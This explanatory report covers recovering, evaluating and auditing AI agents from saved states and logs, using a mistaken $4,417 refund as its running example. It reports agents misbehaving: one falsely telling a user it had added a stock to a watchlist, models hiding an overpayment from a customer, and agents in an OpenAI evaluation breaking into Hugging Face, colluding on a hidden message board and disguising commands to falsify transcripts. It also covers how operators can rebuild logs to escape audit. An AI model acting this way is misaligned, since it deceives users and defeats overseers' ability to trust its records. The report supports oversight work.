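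Yang and colleagues also built a recovery controller on LangGraph's checkpoints. It never succeeded on the scheduling failures that came after committed work, while DART always succeeded and repeated only one action. Rerunning the whole task also succeeded but repeated 25.5 actions. On the navigation failures, the LangGraph controller did as well as DART. Its failure in every scheduling run is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, where it succeeded in every run on a scheduling set balanced between the two types of failure. In a separate, clearer demonstration, DART refused to restore a subtask whose output two finished subtasks had used, but the LangGraph-style restore went ahead and invalidated both.

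In an audit across five domains, DART allowed 35 restores and blocked 12. According to specifications the team had written beforehand, none of the allowed restores was unsafe and none of the blocks was unnecessary. Even if the cases had been a random sample, finding no unsafe restores among 35 would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 8%. The team chose the cases itself, and there was no independent audit.

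DART depends on people to define each subtask's boundaries, inputs and outputs, and the rules on side effects. One of DART's authors took 27 minutes to do this for the scheduling domain. If a subtask's definition leaves out something the subtask reads, DART can miss a dependency and allow an invalid restore.

DART reacts to timeouts, errors, missing inputs and explicit rule violations, but it doesn't check for silent failures, which are wrong results that raise no error. It would not detect the $4,417 plan unless a gate compared the amount with the price and reported a failure. It also would not detect the outdated calendar in its own example.

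### Whether a whole rerun is always safe

Rerunning a task may repeat its external side effects, as Mraz and colleagues note. In the calendar example, a full rerun would read the calendars again, choose a time and send a second set of invitations. Three people would then have two meetings in their calendars, one at a time that may not suit them. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe a full rerun as "always safe but wasteful", and DART relies on it whenever it refuses a restore.

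The experiments don't settle the matter, although every whole rerun counted as a success. The audit compared lasting side effects in only 31 of its 54 cases, and in none of the scheduling or navigation cases, so a rerun that submitted the same form twice could have passed.

Rerunning the whole task is safe if it only reads data, if the harness runs it in a fresh copy of the environment, or if every action has a key that still identifies it in the new run. Keys are not enough for the calendar, because the new invitations are for a different time. The assistant has to cancel the old invitations before it sends new ones. DART's formal argument allows this, since it rules out restoring a subtask only if nobody compensates for the later work or rolls it back too. If the harness cannot compensate for an action, it should stop and ask a person instead of starting again.

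### Reusing earlier results

A resumed run may contain results from hours or days ago, and the harness must determine which ones to keep. Mraz and colleagues propose recording everything a task reads and writes, which they call its footprint. An old result is still valid if nothing the task read has changed since.

Suppose the shop has paid out $4,417 and then resumes the refund run from the end of the lookup. Suppose also that the agent had searched for earlier refunds.

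| Saved result | What the agent read | Changed since? | Reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price is $38 | The price in the order record | No | Yes |
| There is no earlier refund | The list of refunds for order 4417 | Yes | No |
| The item qualifies for a refund | The returns policy and the purchase date | No | Yes |

The search for refunds is the hard case because it originally returned nothing, so there is no record whose version the harness could check for changes. The harness has to save the search itself and run it again. Mraz and colleagues suggest treating agents' searches this way, as databases do with queries.

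The level of detail the harness tracks also matters. If it treats the whole order record as one item, the new refund entry changes that item, and the harness looks up the price again unnecessarily. If it tracks too little, it may keep an outdated result. The paper doesn't specify the right level or test reuse. Its experiments on four programming tasks show only that untracked dependencies cause errors when agents work in parallel. On one task, adding the missing dependencies to the plan removed the errors, and the agents still finished 1.23 times as fast as when they worked one after another.

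A result can be wrong even if its inputs haven't changed. If the faulty plan relied only on the customer's message and the price, its inputs haven't changed, and this rule would let the harness reuse the plan to refund $4,417. The harness should therefore reuse a result only if it also passed its criterion, and should check the result again if the developer has since corrected that criterion.

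## Testing agents from the same saved state

Suppose the shop wants to know which of two models is better at correcting a mistake. If both start the refund task from the beginning, one might plan the correct $38 refund every time and have nothing to correct, while the other might go wrong only on confusing requests. The shop couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the models or from the situations they reached. To give both models the same problem, it can restore the state just after the mistaken $4,417 payment in a copy of its systems with a test account.

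To find the cause of a failure, developers restore a saved state, sample a step again and let the agent continue live. Evaluators use the same method to test agents, starting each attempt from the same saved state and varying the model, its instructions or its permissions. Every attempt has the same history up to that point, so luck in the earlier stages can't affect the comparison.

### How many continuations to run

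A single continuation shows only one thing the agent might do. To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, the evaluator resumes the state n times, calculates the share p of continuations that show the behaviour, and puts an interval around it. The Wilson interval is suitable for small samples and for rates near zero. Its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

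Suppose a model's messages to the customer omit the overpayment in 3 of 20 continuations. The observed rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 36%. With 30 omissions in 200 continuations, the interval narrows to between 11% and 21%. An evaluator comparing two models needs about 120 continuations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 15% and 30%. If the omission never occurs in n continuations, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 continuations without a single case to show that the rate is below 1%.

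These figures apply only to the restored state. A model that always reports an overpayment of $4,379 might overlook one of $8, and running more continuations from the state with the larger overpayment would not reveal this. The evaluator needs to test from many different states to support a general claim.

Simulated users also add variation. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), researchers sent the same recorded request to a simulated user five times at each of 30 checkpoints and rejected six of the 150 resulting messages.

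### SecondChance: how the test works

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) built a set of saved states from mistakes that agents made on their own. Most earlier recovery tests insert a fault, such as a tool that stops working, so the agent gets a sign that something is wrong. Agents' own mistakes often give no such sign. For example, a call that enables roaming on the wrong phone line returns a success message.

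Ten open-weight models produced 4,568 usable attempts at tasks from three benchmarks. The τ²-bench tasks involve a simulated customer of a telecom company or a bank. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, supplies scripted requests, and AppWorld simulates a person's apps. Software compared the changes made in each attempt with a reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors, including some in successful attempts. A fixed procedure then selected 129 checkpoints (38 from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld) without using information about how well models recovered from them.

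A flagged change may be a valid alternative to the reference solution, so an AI scan checked the selected cases for doubtful ones. Of the final checkpoints, 27 were reviewed individually, and the other 102 relied only on the software's comparison and the scan.

For each continuation, the harness restores a fresh copy of the environment, along with the history the original agent could see. It checks the copy against the record using earlier tool outputs, database values or hashes (short codes that change if the data change). The tested model can act only after these checks pass. The error is still in place, and the model has to repair it with the ordinary tools. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer responds live because the recorded replies might not fit what the tested model writes.

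Every model continues from each of its checkpoints with four levels of help. The last column shows what each level might look like in the refund run.

| Level | What the agent receives | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The ordinary history | Nothing extra |
| Notified | A notice that an earlier action was a mistake | "An earlier action was a mistake" |
| Localized | The notice and the location of the action | The payment call for $4,417 |
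| Plan-assisted | A description of the error and guidance on repairing it | The overpayment, how to recall it, and when to involve the customer |

Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues also tried to determine whether each error could be fixed. They corrected 57 errors through sequences of permitted actions and showed from the environment's code that no available action could correct another 15. For the remaining 57, they found neither a fix nor a proof that one was impossible, so whether those errors can be fixed is unknown.

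In one of the impossible cases, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order for one share and told the user the stock was on the list. The benchmark requires the order book to return to its original state, but the trading system can only cancel orders, not delete them. "Impossible" here refers to this strict definition of repair, since a customer might be satisfied with a cancellation.

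### SecondChance: results

The ten open-weight models ran on all 129 checkpoints. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, ran only on the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL. One run for each combination of model, checkpoint and level of help gives 5,760 continuations.

Dokme and colleagues score several outcomes separately:

- **Correction:** the error's effect is gone at the end.
- **Task success:** the continuation passes the original benchmark's test.
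- **Protection:** the agent has not damaged other data that it was supposed to preserve.
- **Disclosure:** where there is a user, the agent told them about the error.

A complete recovery requires the first three. In τ²-bench, the agent must also disclose the error, meet the user's goal, follow the policy and make no false claims.

| Level of help | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
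|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notified | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Localized | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Plan-assisted | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model overall. Its unaided rate was 16% (12 of 75 runs), with a 95% interval of 9% to 26% even if the runs were independent. It wasn't tested on AppWorld, so its averages cover different tasks from those of the open-weight models. It still led on τ²-bench and BFCL alone, completing 20 of 75 plan-assisted recoveries, compared with 10 of 74 for Gemma-4-31B, the best open-weight model.

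The rates include errors that may be impossible to fix. On the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. Across all three benchmarks, 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix were never corrected by any model in any run.

Telling most models that an error existed, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. They needed an explanation of what the action had changed and how to undo it. If a gate only reports "stage 4 failed", the agent may not be able to diagnose and repair the failure.

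Agents with a plan corrected the error in 84 BFCL runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

### What task success leaves out

In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task test left the original error in place, and some of these left a duplicate payment. AppWorld's tests check for unwanted side effects, so an evaluator could easily have assumed that a pass meant the data were correct. Most checkpoints were not reviewed individually, so some of the 40 may involve harmless departures from the reference solution, but the duplicate payments were harmful.

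The gap between two models can also be much larger on one measure than on the other. In a supporting study, the researchers ran three continuations from each of the 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix. Without help, GPT-5.5 passed the task test in 36 of 54 runs and corrected none of the errors, while GPT-6.1-sol passed in 50 and corrected 27. A buyer who saw only the task test scores might underestimate the difference between the models.

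Counting corrections alone would also be misleading. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the 38 τ²-bench errors but completed no recoveries, because it failed to meet the user's goal in all ten cases. gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its plan-assisted runs on the fixable τ²-bench errors but corrected none of them. In the refund example, Llama-3.3-70B's result would be like recovering the $4,379 but leaving the customer without the $38, and gpt-oss-20b's would be like apologising for the overpayment without recovering it.

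Whether a recovery counts as complete depends on whether the agent must get the user's consent before fixing the error. The main scoring lets the agent fix the error first and tell the user afterwards. Under that rule, GPT-6.1-sol completed 20 of 54 recoveries unaided in the three-sample study, 32 when told the location and 44 with a plan. If the agent must first explain the error and get the user's agreement, the counts are 9, 2 and 43. Knowing the location made the model more likely to fix the error immediately, which raised its score under the first rule and lowered it under the second. A shop has to choose a rule before it compares agents.

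### Histories that another model wrote

Most continuations in SecondChance start from another model's history. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, always had to repair errors made by open-weight models. It might rarely make those errors itself, and the errors it does make might be easier or harder to repair. The benchmark therefore compares models in the same situation but doesn't measure how often each would recover in ordinary use.

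Some restored histories are incompatible with the tested model's input format. In 12 τ²-bench runs, Llama-3.1-8B couldn't continue because the restored history contained several tool calls at once, which its input format doesn't allow. These runs count as failed recoveries, although the model never got to act.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it didn't write its supposed earlier messages. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), using harmless preferences such as indie or blockbuster games. They selected questions that a model answered consistently, inserted text that argued for the opposite choice as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. It often did this even though it didn't identify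 the text as foreign when asked, so asking a model whether it noticed can't rule out an effect.

The results for agent runs are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 denied producing 88% of transcripts in which an agent had started to do something harmful. But Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts by Opus 4.5, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny producing its own work. On programming runs, Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly everything, including most of its own successful runs. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 claimed successful runs as their own more often than failed ones.

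Part of the apparent recognition came from the evaluation software. When Inspect reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it inserted hidden formatting tags, which Claude Opus 4.5 cited as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags substantially changed the results. Evaluators who resume saved runs should therefore compare the exact input the model receives with what it would have received in the original run.

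Models almost never mentioned a replaced message when Wang and colleagues simply asked them to continue a conversation. Even so, their output can change in less visible ways. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions,

H = −Σ p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when a model strongly favours a few tokens. Each of five older chat models had lower entropy on its own answers than on answers from any of the other four. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. If the same holds for agent histories, a large model's continuations from another model's history may vary more than its ordinary runs do, and the estimated rates would reflect this.

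An error in the history can also affect the next action regardless of who made it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) holds a run fixed and measures which action a small model favours next. In a large share of cases, a failed call became the most likely next action once it appeared in the history, though it had never been the most likely before the failure. A test that starts just after an error therefore measures the tendency to repeat the error as well as the ability to repair it.

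SecondChance offers one way to estimate the effect, because a minority of its continuations start from the tested model's own history. If a model recovers equally often from comparable errors in its own history and in other models' histories, the objection is much weaker for that model.

### Estimating rates from recorded conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI resumes recorded conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take a representative sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove the last response from each, and have the new model write a replacement. Graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model so the company can check its predictions.

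This design takes one continuation from each of many states, which suits questions about overall rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predictions for several GPT-5 models were wrong by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

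To separate the effect of inherited conversations from other errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. The estimated rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest error in the forecast was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real product.

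This result is reassuring for closely related models, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may behave much more alike than GPT-6.1-sol and a small open-weight model do. The comparison also used chats with a single new response, not long agent runs.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next action depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to predict. For about 120,000 recorded coding runs by employees, OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections. When GPT-5.4 was asked to tell simulated continuations from real ones, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. The rate was only 11.6% when the model imitating the tools lacked the additional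 information. When GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded runs in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Evaluators can study rarer failures by starting a run from a state where the failure has already begun. Wang and colleagues used such tests, and researchers at UK AISI later developed a similar one to examine whether models would sabotage safety research. These tests measure the chance that a model continues the harmful behaviour, not the chance that it starts.

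### ControlScope: different permissions from one state

The inherited-history problem is smaller when the same model produces the run and continues it. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, used DeepSeek's model in this way to study how much of its own plan an agent should be allowed to change. The agent writes a short program that makes many tool calls, and a reviewer based on the same model can intervene while the program is running. Each level of permission includes those before it:

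- **KEEP:** continue the program as written.
- **ARG:** also change the data in the next call, such as a file path.
- **FULL:** also replace the rest of the program.

The software creates a common starting point by repeating, in a separate workspace, all the recorded tool calls up to the chosen moment. It compares the calls, their results and the final files with the record, then lets the branches continue under different permissions. In one task, the agent had at most 100 tool calls to select students from a large set of records. The branches shared the first 88 calls. The original program ran out of calls, while a replacement that read the records in batches finished after 94.

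Ning and colleagues then tested a single early review at 36 such points from 19 tasks. They sampled 216 pairs of continuations, each with one ARG run and one FULL run, and the two runs in every pair had the same outcome. This is weak evidence that the wider permission makes no difference, because the reviewer left the program unchanged in 391 of the 432 decisions, so most pairs compared the same program with itself.

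When the reviewer could intervene throughout a run, the permissions mattered more. On 20 file tasks, agents with KEEP completed 13. With FULL, they completed 15 or 16 if the reviewer used extended reasoning, but only 10 to 13 if it didn't. The team used saved states to investigate two failed runs in which the reviewer had repeatedly replaced the program. They restored the state before each replacement and let that replacement run without further interference. In the first run, 49 of 71 replacements would have reached the goal, and in the second, 46 of 62, so the agent had repeatedly found working solutions and discarded them.

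As a remedy, the team tried keeping the first replacement and forbidding later ones. In 23 runs, this fixed none of the failures and turned three successes into failures. Those three failed because the first replacement was inadequate and the later review that had completed the repair was no longer allowed to do so.

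## What a reviewer can verify from the record

Developers who restore and replay their own runs can usually trust their own files, but outsiders have less reason to trust them. Suppose the shop's agent refunded $4,417 for a $38 item, and the shop claims the $4,379 overpayment from its insurer. The insurer asks how the refund happened. The shop has a financial interest in the answer and holds most of the evidence on its own servers, so the insurer needs an audit record, which is stored evidence of the run that someone other than its operator can examine.

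### Questions about a past run

| Question | Evidence that answers it | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The calls in order, with their arguments and results | A payment call for $4,417, which succeeded |
| On what information? | The input that the model and the checks received | An order record with a price of $38 |
| Under which criterion? | The rule as it stood at the time | "The amount is a positive number" |
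| Who approved it? | The person or program, and exactly what they approved | Software; no person saw the plan |
| Is the record complete? | A source outside the operator's control | The payment service's own list of refunds |

A detailed log can cover everything in this table except completeness. If the shop deleted the payment entry, the remaining entries could still look like an ordinary run.

The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to answer several questions after a serious incident, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. The record of a run can help answer the first two, but the third requires evidence from the model's training.

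### What to store with each verdict

An entry that reads "plan: passed" would not help the insurer much. Suppose the gate worked as written, but its rule, "the amount is a positive number", was too weak, and after the incident the developer replaced it with "the amount equals the order price". The old plan would fail the new rule, so an insurer who applied that rule would think the harness had ignored its gate. A fuller entry prevents this misunderstanding.

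| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Output judged | Refund plan, first attempt, with its hash |
| Criterion | Refund amount, version 3: "the amount is a positive number" |
| Evidence read | The plan only |
| Decided by | Code in the harness, version 2.4 |
| Verdict | Pass |
| Time | 14:02:11, two seconds before the payment |

The insurer can see from this entry that the gate did not check the price. The evidence field matters even more when the judge is a model. In Im's study, the model that rejected valid requests had received only an incomplete summary, and a reviewer reading the full conversation would not know that without the evidence field.

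When a model acts as the judge, the developer should also store its exact version, the prompt, settings such as temperature, and the response, because the provider may later withdraw the model, and even the same model may give a different verdict next time. The recorded time of the check shows whether the harness ran it before or after the payment.

The hash of the output ties the verdict to one version of the work. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested this with QuantHarness, a harness for agents that write trading strategies. After a judge had approved the strategies for 30 tasks, the team altered the code in 14 of them. The harness blocked all 14 when it compared hashes before accepting the final version, and accepted all 14 under the earlier approval when it did not. The team had only added a comment to the code, which did not change how the strategies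 behaved, but a harness without the check would have accepted a harmful change too.

Reviewers also need to know whether the approver had the authority to approve. *behalf* (2026), a small open-source project, records each delegation of an action, from a person through agents and sub-agents to the tool. In its documentation's refund example, the record should show whether the person at the start of the chain ever authorised a refund of that size. If this can't be known, the software marks it as unknown instead of attributing the action to whatever name the caller supplied.

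### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes it harder to change a log unnoticed. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its content and that earlier hash:

h_n = H(entry_n, h_(n−1)),

where H is the hash function. Here is a chain for part of the refund run, with hashes shortened to four characters for illustration.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
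|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 4417 found, price $38 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Plan: refund $4,417 | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | Payment of $4,417 succeeded | b290 | 4fd8 |

If someone changes the amount in entry 2 to $38, the insurer recalculates the hash, gets 95aa instead of b290, and knows that the entry has changed. If the person also replaces b290 with 95aa in entry 2, the link from entry 3 no longer matches.

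But an operator who controls the whole file can recalculate entry 3 as well. The altered chain would then end in a new hash, say e063, and pass every check. The operator could also remove entry 2, link entry 3 to entry 1, and recalculate. Removing the last entry is even easier, because the first two already form a valid chain.

*halo-record*, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, applies this method to agents. It writes a record for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. To calculate a record's hash, it leaves out the record's own hash field, adds the previous record's hash, and converts the result to a standard form so that different programs produce the same bytes. It then applies SHA-256, a common hash function. The first record uses 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. Anyone can repeat the calculation without a password or key.

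Without outside evidence, a chain in the operator's own hands can expose only accidental damage and tampering by people who could not rebuild it. The project's documentation warns that an operator can delete a bad day's entries and rebuild the chain, and the same recalculation works after an edit. The documentation's claim that such a chain proves nobody edited or reordered the entries is therefore too strong.

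### What an outside witness adds

To detect a rebuilt chain, the insurer needs a hash recorded before the change. A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores the number of entries and the latest hash at intervals. For the refund run, it would store "3 entries, 4fd8". If the shop later presents a chain whose third entry has the hash e063, or a chain with only two entries, the insurer can see that someone changed it. The chain can still grow, because the insurer only compares the third entry's hash with the one the witness stored.

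The witness never sees what the entries contain. The reviewer does have to trust the witness, since an organization that runs its own could change the deposit too. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in arguing for one, though the argument is sound. In August 2026, he described the adopters as mostly engineers and security researchers trying out the project.

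The timing of the deposits also matters. If the harness sends one every midnight, the shop could discover the 14:02 overpayment at 15:00, delete the entries and rebuild the chain before the next deposit. *arcaeon ledger*, another small project, therefore measures security by the longest gap between deposits, not the average. Before sending a payment, the harness could wait for the witness to confirm a deposit that includes the plan. This would delay the payment slightly but prevent the shop from hiding the plan.

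The witness's count covers only entries that were in the chain at the time of the deposit, so it cannot be used to detect an action that the software never recorded, although *halo-record*'s documentation describes the witness as the way to establish completeness. If the agent makes a payment through a route that bypasses the recorder, the chain and the witness will still agree, but the payment will be missing from both. To find it, the insurer would have to compare the log with the payment service's records.

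A hash chain preserves false entries just as well as true ones, so an intact chain doesn't show that an entry is true. For example, a tool may have reported "refund sent" when it sent nothing.

### Comparing the log with saved checkpoints

An operator that keeps both a log and checkpoints can also check one against the other. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, do this for simulations in which several agents move around and compete for objects. Their software keeps a journal with the starting state and every later change. To audit a run, a separate program does the following:

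1. It checks the sequence numbers and the hash chain.
2. It applies the recorded changes to the starting state, one after another, without calling a model.
3. It compares the hash of the state before and after each change with the journal.
4. It compares the reconstructed state with the saved checkpoints.

Suppose the journal contains a planned refund of $38, but the checkpoint after planning contains $4,417. Comparing them would reveal the contradiction, but the insurer would still have to find out which amount was right.

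Across 12 scripted runs, the reconstruction matched all 156 checkpoints. The team then made 1,332 corrupted journals by deleting, duplicating, swapping or changing records, or by cutting off the end. The audit rejected all of them when it could use a separately kept copy of the original final record. Without that copy, it accepted all 144 journals that ended early at a complete step. In another 12 cases, the team changed some descriptive data and recalculated the hashes. The internal checks accepted all 12, but a comparison with the original fingerprints detected the changes. The failures without outside evidence are more informative than the 100% rejection rate, since the team chose which corruptions to test.

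Chen and colleagues conclude that the replay verifies consistency but not authenticity. The journal leaves out the simulated world's fixed configuration, separate text logs and the state of the models. None of the 12 runs used a language model. The team also had 30 older recordings of runs with language models, but could use them only to reconstruct the agents' positions. It excluded 109 of 1,080 time steps because the recorded observations did not match. A reviewer may find similar gaps in other recordings that were not designed for replay.

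### Finding the evidence in the files

A complete, unaltered record can still be hard to use. Mao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 audit 44 run records from the test in which they had altered approved strategies. In 16 records the strategy was unchanged, in 14 the harness had blocked an altered version, and in the other 14 it had accepted one.

The auditor had to find 12 or 13 items in each record, such as the validation report, the judge's proposal and the approved code, and return the correct location and hash for each. It received every record in three forms. Mao and colleagues then tried to replay the decision using only the files the auditor had found.

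| What the auditor received | Requested evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with descriptive names and links | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files with numbers for names and no links | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The low score for the final files is unsurprising, because they lacked most of the evidence. The unorganised files had the same contents as the organised ones, but the auditor could make only 12 tool calls per record, and a complete replay needed 16 or 17 items. With more calls, it might have found everything and replayed the decisions. It could request several kinds of evidence in a single call only with the organised files, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of good organisation from the benefit of a better search tool.

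The replay required every item, so an auditor who missed even one scored zero. It reran the validation and the historical trading test, then used the saved approval to determine whether the harness should have accepted the code. It did not rerun the judge, so a successful replay doesn't show that the judge was right to approve the strategy. Fourteen of the 44 successful replays correctly reproduced a decision to accept altered code.

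The experiment also does not test whether the auditor can recognise a bad decision, because the score counts only locations and hashes. The auditor knew which kinds of evidence to look for, whereas an insurer might not know that an earlier version of the plan existed. Nobody had tampered with the records, and no human auditor took part. Even so, the result is a good reason to store each stage's files under a recognisable name together with the stage's verdict, since this takes little work at the time.

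### Two investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two groups of investigators later worked from different records.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible. It had used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and it estimates that this took hours instead of days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face had recovered some of the intruder's logs from an outside server the intruder used as a base. It matched these with its own platform logs and deciphered most of the encrypted contents.

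The 17,600 actions are those that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. Fortune (2026) reports that most failed, and investigators had to find the ones that succeeded. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that doing this by hand was impractical. At one action per minute, reading them all would take a person 12 days without a break.

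OpenAI had its own records but did not at first connect them with Hugging Face's investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

The second group could see the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of an unauthorised message board where roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

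Hugging Face believed that the intruder wanted to steal the evaluation's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Hugging Face's timeline also refers to a single agent. Its logs were good evidence of what the intruder did to its systems, but Hugging Face had to infer the motive and the number of agents. In this case, the model's written reasoning gave the investigators much more evidence of motive, although such reasoning is not certain evidence either.

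#### How complete the transcripts were

Wijk and colleagues estimated how complete their transcripts were by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. The shop's insurer could use the same method by taking 100 refunds from the payment service's statement and looking for each one in the agent's log.

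The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators could see. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. OpenAI also set the investigation's date range, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

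The transcripts included approximate times for the start and end of a run but not for each action. The investigators had to reconstruct the order of events, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A time on every entry would have made this work unnecessary.

#### Whether the agents had altered the evidence

Some agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they thought the scoring program would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls where the agent had made one command look like another. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments. They did not see any agent succeed in deleting or editing entries on the message board, but they could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it.

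If a witness had stored a fingerprint of the board on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether the board changed after that date. The fingerprint would not have exposed the disguised commands, because the transcript entries for them were already false when they were recorded. To catch those commands, the operator needs a recorder that the agent cannot reach, or a second log from the system that received them.

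#### Auditing with AI models

The investigators could not read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It initially missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They still judged that they could not have done the work in the available time without it.

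This makes the perfect retrieval score in the QuantHarness experiment less reassuring. Interpreting a million words of unfamiliar reasoning is much harder than finding a named file, so an auditor that can find the file may not interpret the reasoning reliably.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

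These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

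A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Even for systems that do, these articles do not require a hash chain, an outside witness or enough saved state to replay a run. A company could therefore comply with them and still be unable to prove to an insurer that its log was complete.

### Full records and privacy

The records most useful to a reviewer often expose the most about the customer. To replay the refund run, the insurer needs the customer's messages, the order and everything the model read. Those files may include a name, an address and a reason for the return that the customer would not want an insurer to see. EU data-protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they hold and how long they keep it, and it often gives people a right to have their data erased.

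*halo-record* keeps a hash and a redacted summary of each argument instead of the original. The documentation says this keeps out secrets and personal data "by construction", but Help Net Security explains that the redaction looks for common patterns. Pattern matching can find a card number but may miss a sentence about a customer's illness.

Hashes don't always hide the original data either. If the shop stores a plain hash of a refund amount below $10,000, there are only about a million possible amounts, and a computer can try them all in seconds. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, to the amount before calculating the hash. The shop must then protect the salt as carefully as the original data.

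A reviewer can use a hash to confirm that a document is the original, but cannot recover the document from it, so a record containing only hashes and summaries is not enough for replay. The shop can keep the originals in a separate, restricted store and put only salted hashes in the chain. If a customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes the message and its salt, and the chain remains valid. The insurer can then see that a message existed and when it arrived, but not what it said. The shop should record the deletion and its reason as a new entry, because otherwise the insurer could not tell a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide evidence.

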